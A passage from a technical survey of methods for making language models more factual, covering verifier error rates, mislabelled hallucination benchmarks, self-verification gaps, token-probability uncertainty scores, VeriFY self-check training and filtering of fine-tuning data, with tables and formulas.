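*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* includes an audit of the verifier VeriScore on text from a small model. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims written by Llama 3.1 8B and five retrained versions of it. They saw the search results but not VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two researchers agreed on a label, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

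In the original model's biographies, VeriScore accepted an average of 12 claims out of 27.6. Combining this with the audit gives an s of about 68% and an f of about 3%. These are rough estimates, because the audit pooled several versions of the model and two kinds of prompt. They can be set beside the figures for the other two systems:

| Verifier | s | f | Kept claims that are false | Rejected claims that are not false |
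|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini on cardiology | 98% | 61% | 3% | 53% |
| VeriScore on Llama 3.1 8B biographies | 68% | 3% | 3% | 35% |
| Court-citation program | 97% | 6.5% | 1% | 19% |

The first two verifiers would look equally good in a study that reported only the accuracy of the filtered text, because the text they accept contains the same share of errors. The cardiology verifier missed most of the errors it was given, but the answers contained few to begin with. VeriScore caught nearly all of the many errors in the biographies but also rejected about a third of the supported claims.

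Changing a verifier's instructions can also reverse the kind of mistake it makes. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers to short questions from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and had a person label each one. They gave several judges the benchmark's reference answers and one of two main rules. The strict rule treats anything the reference doesn't support as a hallucination. The factual rule counts only contradictions and false details, so it allows true additions. The table is calculated from their counts for Mistral 7B's 300 answers, of which 147 were correct.

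| Judge | Correct answers passed, strict rule | Factual rule | Hallucinated answers passed, strict rule | Factual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 73% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59% | 90% | 22% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 77% | 18% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56% | 99% | 28% | 76% |

Under the strict rule, GPT-5.4 rejected nearly every correct answer, usually because the full answer contained details missing from the short reference. Under the factual rule, Llama 3 8B accepted almost everything. All the judges had applied that rule correctly to simple test cases, so success on such cases is weak evidence that a small verifier will work on real text.

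### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

People also make mistakes when they label the benchmarks used to rank verifiers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four large models judged each example. If a model disagreed with the label and three automatic judges found no fault in its reasoning, people rechecked the example.

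Of the 344 examples reviewed, 117 had wrong labels, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong in only 68. The mislabeled and ambiguous examples together make up 16% of the full set. One ambiguous example depends on knowing that "United" and "the Red Devils" are the same football club.

After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. Its score rose, but several larger models' scores rose more. It had also scored highest on the ambiguous examples with their original labels, so part of its earlier high ranking came from matching doubtful labels.

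The method may have favoured large models. A wrong label was found only if one of the four models disagreed with it, so corrections could only move labels towards an answer that at least one of them had given. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking but kept closely related models in it.

Many of the wrong labels marked supported claims as unsupported. After the labels were corrected, the number of supported examples in one set of news summaries rose from 47 to 62, and the number of unsupported ones fell from 47 to 21. Under the old labels, correctly passing one of these mislabeled claims would have counted as a false pass, making the verifier's false-pass rate, f, look too high.

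Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% figure to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced their sample. But 6.7% of the labels in this sample were wrong, and most of the compact verifiers compared earlier differ by only one to three points.

### Scoring a filter with its own verifier

In the earlier example with 40 true claims in 100, a verifier with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2 kept 36 true claims and 12 false ones, a precision of 75%. If the same verifier then scores the filtered text, all 48 claims pass again and the measured precision is 100%. This measurement misses the 12 false claims, and even a verifier that guessed would score 100%.

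In practice the score may fall slightly below 100%, because the second pass may split the text into claims differently. In the Llama audit, two VeriScore runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Such a shortfall would reflect the verifier's inconsistency rather than its accuracy.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct a score for a judge's known mistakes. The share of claims that a verifier accepts is the k of the retention formula, and solving that formula for the true precision gives

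p = (k − f) / (s − f)

With k = 0.48, this gives the correct starting precision of 40%. The correction has to be applied to the original text, and ps/k then gives the precision of the filtered version, 75%. It doesn't work on text the same verifier has already filtered, because every remaining claim passes, true or false, so s and f are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0.

Using a different model to score the text may only partly solve the problem. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' study, the measured benefit of deletion varied across three judges and was largest for the one that had also been the verifier. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) studied the same problem in machine translation and found that choosing training data with an automatic metric distorted that metric's scores and those of other metrics that correlate with it.

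### What a sound test needs

A second verifier is useful mainly for finding doubtful verdicts. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 74% of the claims that both judged. Flagging only the claims that both refuted would have cut the number of flags from 606 to 383 and raised the share that were real hallucinations from 47% to 61%, but it would have missed 50 of the 284 real hallucinations among the original flags. Among the accepted claims in the blind review, 27% of those that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. But GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may overlook its own errors.

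The choice of second verifier can also decide the result. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five models judge 200 answers from each of two 8-billion-parameter models. The share of answers flagged as hallucinated ranged from 3.5% to 39%, depending on the judge and on which model wrote the answers.

A test therefore also needs human labels on samples of both kept and deleted claims, from people who can't see the verdicts. If k is the share of claims kept, a the share of kept claims that are false and b the share of deleted claims that are true, then precision after filtering is 1 − a, and

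s = k(1 − a) / [k(1 − a) + (1 − k)b]

f = ka / [ka + (1 − k)(1 − b)]

Auditors who label only the deleted claims can measure b, but not how many errors the verifier missed. If they label only the kept claims, they can measure the final precision but can't tell how many true claims the verifier deleted.

The samples have to be large enough to contain some of the rarer mistakes. The review of 100 accepted cardiology claims found only five errors, which is why the estimated range for f is so wide. In the example where 40 of 100 claims are true, if people have labelled 100 true and 100 false claims, Lee and colleagues' formula gives the starting precision a margin of about 7.5 points either way. Scoring more text automatically can't reduce that margin.

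Human labels contain errors too. The two people in the Llama audit agreed on 78% of verdicts about web evidence, and Seo and colleagues' annotators at first agreed on only 52% of the difficult examples. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge's verdicts with imperfect labels measures only the judge's agreement with the annotator. If the annotator's error rates are known, the result can be corrected, but the correction assumes that the annotator and the judge make mistakes independently.

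Values of s and f measured on one model's text may not hold for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers can reuse them only if they stay the same on the new text. That assumption is risky because *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic metrics' errors in judging accuracy vary from system to system.

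## Using the small model's own judgement as the filter

Most of the verifiers described so far check claims against evidence. A small model running on a laptop with no document collection or search engine has to check its own claims. Recognising a fact is a different task from producing one, so the model may reject some of its own false claims, even though we might expect it to accept a false birth year that it wrote itself. For example, naming the capital of France requires picking one name from the model's whole vocabulary, while judging whether Paris is the capital only requires choosing between yes and no.

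### The gap between producing a fact and recognising it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, study this difference, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. Their measure of generation, U_G, is the model's average probability of giving the correct answer. To measure verification, they show the model candidate answers, of which a share α are wrong. If s is again the share of true candidates that the model accepts and f the share of false ones, verification accuracy is

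U_V = (1 − α)s + α(1 − f)

With α = 0.5, this is balanced accuracy. If only a tenth of the candidates were wrong, a model could score 0.9 by accepting everything. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of always giving the more common verdict, which is the larger of α and 1 − α.

In a self-filter, the candidates are the model's own answers, so α is 1 − U_G. The gap is then defined as the accuracy of the model's verdicts on those answers minus U_G, without the correction, so a positive gap is weak evidence that a filter would work. For example, a model that answers 40% of questions correctly and rejects all its answers would be right in 60% of its verdicts. Its gap would be 20 points, but the filter would delete every answer, including the correct ones.

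To see where the gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. They trained eight open models, four with 3 to 4 billion parameters and four with 11 to 14 billion, on ten rewordings of each fact. All eight learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. At one stage, a model could recognise the cure well above chance but almost never name it. With more training the gap usually closed, sooner in the larger models, although it never closed in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini.

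They then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off, at a higher level in the larger models. A small model that has gone through several rounds of training may therefore recognise many facts it can no longer produce, but it will recognise fewer than a larger model would.

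A self-filter can help only with facts in this middle range. A model can neither state nor check a fact that hardly appeared in its training text, and it makes few mistakes on facts that appeared often. A self-filter would also let outdated claims through, because when the training text replaced an old answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct.

GPT-5.4, a large model, gave the right score for half of the basketball games it was asked about from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. If half the claims were true, a filter with those acceptance rates (s = 0.8 for true claims, f = 0.12 for false ones) would raise precision from 50% to 87% and keep 46% of the claims. But the researchers supplied the altered scores, and a model would probably accept more than 12% of its own wrong answers because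 it has already rated them as likely.

Smaller versions of the same commercial models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, had a wider gap. They also remained better at accepting correct statements than at rejecting false ones, so a filter built on them would have a high f. GPT-5.4 Nano declined most questions about the less documented subjects, but it did not abstain in the same way when asked to check an answer. Longer reasoning did little to improve overall verification accuracy. It made the GPT-5.4 models more likely to accept both true and false statements, and Gemini 3 less likely to accept either.

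An older result seems to show that a model that writes inaccurately can still be excellent at checking facts. In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) had four models write short paragraphs about Wikipedia subjects. FLAN-T5, with 11 billion parameters, was the least accurate, with only 10% of its sentences factual, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5. But it beat GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT on most measures at verifying other text.

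It did so with access to retrieved passages. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia subjects, FLAN-T5 was right 93.8% of the time with the passages and 74.4% without them. On FM2, a harder set that people wrote as part of a game, its accuracy fell from 82.0% with passages to 59.5% without them, where guessing would give about 50%. ChatGPT was more accurate than FLAN-T5 on both sets when neither had evidence. The experiment therefore supports using small verifiers that are given retrieved passages, but offers much less support for having a small model check its claims from memory.

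### Word probabilities as a warning sign

The self-check that needs the least computation uses the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token as it writes, so it requires no further prompting. Low probabilities may mark the places where the model is uncertain. *MUCH* tests this on 4,873 short answers to factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German, written by four small instruction-tuned models.

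A simple program splits each answer at punctuation marks and common words such as "was" and "the". Splitting all the answers took 0.2% of the time the models needed to write them, but the pieces often don't make sense as claims on their own. If an answer names Clovis as the first Carolingian king, the wrong piece is little more than his name, and deleting it would leave an incomplete sentence.

The researchers scored each claim by multiplying the scores of its tokens, leaving out common words. Multiplying worked better than averaging, though it can make long claims look doubtful.

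The table compares five ways of scoring a token. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random wrong claim is scored as more doubtful than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column is the extra running time, including splitting, as a share of the time spent writing the answers.

| Score | ROC-AUC | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.746 | 22.4% |
| Spread of probability over the possible next tokens (entropy) | 0.737 | 0.5% |
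| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.732 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the token written | 0.732 | 0.5% |

CCP and SAR also run a separate entailment model, so they don't rely purely on the small model's own judgement. CCP takes longer to run than the answer took to generate, and it improves on entropy by 0.035. Entropy takes almost no time to compute.

All five scores are above 0.72, the minimum needed for a filter that passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Reaching that minimum doesn't guarantee such a filter, and none of the five methods comes close to it. When the best method's threshold is set to pass 90% of true claims, it also passes 52% of false ones (s = 0.9, f = 0.52).

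The next table estimates what that filter would do for each model. The share of true claims is calculated from two published figures, the share of answers that contain an error and how much of those answers is wrong on average. The last two columns assume that the detection rates *MUCH* gives for the four models together also hold for each model separately.

| Model | Answers with a wrong claim | Claims true before | Claims kept | Claims true after |
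|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.4% | 79% | 82% | 86% |
| Ministral 8B | 63.7% | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 48% | 70% | 61% |

For Gemma, a verifier with f = 0.2 would reach 80% instead of 61%. Deleting claims more selectively doesn't help much either. At the threshold where four out of five flags are correct, the best method finds only 23.5% of the wrong claims. Deleting the flagged claims would raise the share of true claims across all four models from about 70% to 75%.

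Ordinary text is probably harder to filter than the benchmark's answers, because the benchmark left out many ambiguous claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled the claims using a relevant Wikipedia page, and the benchmark kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim in it. This removed 39% of the claims. The remaining labels agreed well with those of two human annotators.

With f at 0.52, word probabilities are a poor basis for deleting text. They might still help decide which claims to send first to a slower verifier that reads evidence, because the entropy score takes very little compute.

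### Training a model to check its answer first

VeriFY trains a model to question its own answer before giving it, instead of relying on the token probabilities the model produces as it writes. *Do I Really Know?* introduced the method in February 2026 and applied it to eight instruction-tuned models of 2 to 12 billion parameters.

The training examples are written-out checks, which the researchers call verification traces. One starts with the question of who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared:

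1. The small model answers Dwight Eisenhower.
2. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, writes a question that tests the same fact in different words, here asking which leader held office in the year the comic strip first appeared.
3. The small model answers this question without seeing its first answer. It names Harry Truman, in 1950.
4. The small model answers the original question again, now with the check in view, and says Truman.
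5. Gemma compares the two answers to the original question. They disagree, so the trace ends with a statement that the model doesn't know.

If the answers had agreed, the trace would have ended with the answer. After training, the small model writes the whole trace itself, including the check question, and only the last line is meant for the user. The check in this example identified the right president, but the trace still trains the model to decline. Like a filter, VeriFY can withhold an answer but doesn't replace it with a better one.

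The researchers built traces from the training questions of TriviaQA, which come with reference answers. They kept a trace only if the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second disagreed. They discarded traces in which the model repeated its mistake, since these would have taught it to trust a wrong answer. But the model can also repeat its mistakes in use, and a consistency check can't catch them.

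Ordinary training on these traces would make every word in them more likely, including "Eisenhower". To avoid teaching the mistake, the researchers leave false stages out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = −Σ log p(t | all earlier text), summed over tokens t in stages without a false answer

In this version, called minimal masking, the false stage remains as context for what follows, so the model can learn how to respond to a mistake without learning to make it. Span masking leaves out everything up to and including the last false stage, which can be most of the trace.

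The table shows the results of minimal masking for the models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, as percentages of TriviaQA test questions. The models declined to answer the rest.

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Drop in right answers | Drop in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.5, 54.4 | 40.8, 17.5 | 7% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5, 50.0 | 40.5, 13.7 | 10% | 66% |
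| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5, 62.3 | 21.4, 12.4 | 2% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1, 52.5 | 42.8, 14.1 | 8% | 67% |

These results don't match the abstract of *Do I Really Know?*, which reports reductions in wrong answers of 9.7% to 53.3%. The drop in right answers also slightly understates how many right answers the check withholds, because training turned some other answers into right ones. Gemma 2 2B declined to answer 6.2% of all questions that it had previously answered correctly, but its right answers fell by only 4.1 points. The study's measure of recall accounts for these refusals by dividing the right answers by the right answers plus the refusals that replaced a right answer, which gives 89.7% for Gemma 2 2B.

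In the filter notation, s is roughly 0.90 to 0.98 and f is roughly 0.33 to 0.58. Span masking on Gemma 3 4B gave the best separation, leaving 51.7% right and 10.4% wrong, so s was about 0.91 and f about 0.24. These values are close to those assumed for the verifier in the worked examples, and the method used no evidence when answering.

Llama 3.2 3B benefited least, possibly because it already declined 15% of the questions before training. In the larger group, minimal masking cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers by about a third, from 14.8% to 10.1%.

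The usual alternative is to train a model to refuse the questions it got wrong, without any checking. For Gemma 2 2B, this left 13.2% of answers wrong and 46.6% right. VeriFY without masking also left 13.2% wrong but kept 49.3% right, so the written check added 2.7 points of correct answers at the same error rate. Another option is to generate several answers and abstain when they disagree. This worked tolerably for the Gemma models, but Qwen2.5-3B answered only 14.8% of questions correctly. The researchers observed that the small Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether two answers matched.

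The benefit of masking is less clear. In three of the four small models, minimal masking produced more right answers than no masking, but also more wrong ones. For Gemma 2 2B, right answers rose by 5.1 points and wrong ones by 4.3. Much of the effect may therefore come from the models answering more often, which a lower threshold would also produce. Only Llama 3.2 3B gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

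A self-check also depends on how much the model already knows. On HotpotQA, which was not used in training, Gemma 3 4B originally answered 27.1% of questions correctly and 72.3% incorrectly. With span masking, it answered 18.8% correctly and 20.9% incorrectly. The check stopped most of the errors, but more than half of the remaining answers were wrong.

The training examples also have to fit the model, apparently because a model doesn't learn the limits of its own knowledge from another model's mistakes. After training on traces from Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5-3B still declined only 4% of the TriviaQA questions, and its precision stayed at 57.8%. Traces from the larger Qwen2.5-7B raised its precision to 69.5%, and the 3B model's own traces raised it to 78.5%.

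VeriFY withholds short answers rather than sentences, and the published experiments don't cover longer text. To use it on a biography, a system would have to turn each claim into a question and check it separately.

### Filtering the training text

Another approach is to filter text once, before training, so that the finished model writes fewer false claims and its output needs no check afterwards. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compares ways of doing this with three instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters. The models wrote biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms.

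The researchers used two kinds of training text: Wikipedia text and ten answers the model wrote about each subject. They split both into claims. An external filter used MiniCheck, a small verifier, to check the claims in the model's answers against the Wikipedia article, and kept those that MiniCheck found to be supported. This filter left the Wikipedia text unchanged, on the assumption that all its claims were correct.

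An internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations as it processes a claim and predicts whether the claim is true. Llama 3 8B then merged the remaining claims into prose. If none remained, a refusal replaced the answer.

Each combination of source and filter produced its own version of each text. To control for length, the researchers cut every version of a text to the number of claims in the version with the fewest, usually keeping the highest-scoring claims. They also trained a control on the same number of claims chosen at random. The table gives the share of claims supported by Wikipedia in biographies of people outside the training set.

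| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Model's own text, external filter | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

On the models' own text, the internal filter beat the external one by 0.1 to 7.9 points for all three models and all three kinds of writing, even though its training text was less accurate. For Mistral's biographies, Wikipedia supported 85.6% of the claims the internal filter kept and, by definition, all of the claims the external filter kept. One explanation is that a correct guess can pass the Wikipedia check, and training on such guesses encourages more guessing. The probe is more likely to reject a claim the model had low confidence in, even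 if the claim is true.

The probe still relied on outside evidence, however, because it was trained on claims that MiniCheck had labelled. MiniCheck also scored the final biographies. The experiment therefore compares a model's internal signals, calibrated with some outside labels, against outside labels alone. On short TriviaQA answers the order reversed, with the external filter ahead by 1.9 points for Mistral and 1.0 for Llama 2.

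Much of the improvement came from writing less, since random selection alone produced about half of Mistral's total gain. The random control kept the same number of claims per text as the real filters, so it probably also taught the model to refuse prompts about people it had little information about. Mistral refused about 29% of prompts after training on either the random or the internally filtered text, compared with 1% before.

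The cost is clearer in numbers of claims per prompt, estimated from the published averages:

| Mistral 7B biographies | Supported claims per prompt | Unsupported claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.5 | 43.9 |
| Random claims | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| External filter | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Internal filter | 5.7 | 1.7 |

The internal filter reduced errors compared with the external one, without losing supported claims. But both models wrote less than a third as many supported claims as the original. Filtering the original biographies instead, with a verifier that had s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, would leave about 17 supported and 9 unsupported claims. At 65%, the filtered text would be less accurate than the trained model's, but it would contain about three times as many supported claims.

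Some of the surviving claims are also nearly empty. When the two filters disagreed, the claims that only the internal filter accepted were shorter than those that only the external filter accepted. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, the internal filter accepted that he was born in Germany and published books, while the external filter accepted that he became a professor at Halle. One biography from the retrained Mistral stated only that Gregor Wentzel "was born and is known for his work". Two people rated 100 of its biographies for detail on a scale from 0 to 2, with refusals counted as 0, and the average was 0.95.

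Gong and colleagues used a similar method to let users choose how strict the model should be. They had Mistral 7B write biographies of 500 people, and GPT-4 split the biographies into claims. They then asked Mistral whether each claim was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence in the claim. They deleted the claims with the lowest confidence one at a time until a check against Wikipedia showed that the rest met a target, such as 80% correct.

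GPT-4 merged the remaining facts into prose, and the researchers repeated the process for ten targets from 10% to 100%. They trained Mistral on the results, with the target written into each prompt, and set aside 50 of the 500 people for validation. After training, the model writes its answer in one pass, without GPT-4 or Wikipedia.

This training helped much more at the 90% and 100% targets than at 80%. At 80%, 18.7% of biographies met the target, compared with 15.9% from the original model without any instruction. The trained model met the 100% target more often than the 90% target (23.6% of biographies compared with 12.6%). A biography with no errors also meets the 90% target, so a user who wants 90% accuracy would do better to ask for 100%. Even then, about three quarters of the biographies would contain at least one unsupported fact.

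The training data may explain part of the shortfall. When no selection of facts met the target, Gong and colleagues left the example out, whereas *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* replaced it with a refusal. Gong and colleagues therefore trained their model on fewer examples of how to respond when it has almost no information about a person.

They report that the trained model gives more information than the original at the same accuracy, although the two curves are close. Their measure of information counts every fact, true or false. They also had no control that deleted facts at random, so the results don't separate the benefit of choosing the right facts from the benefit of writing fewer.
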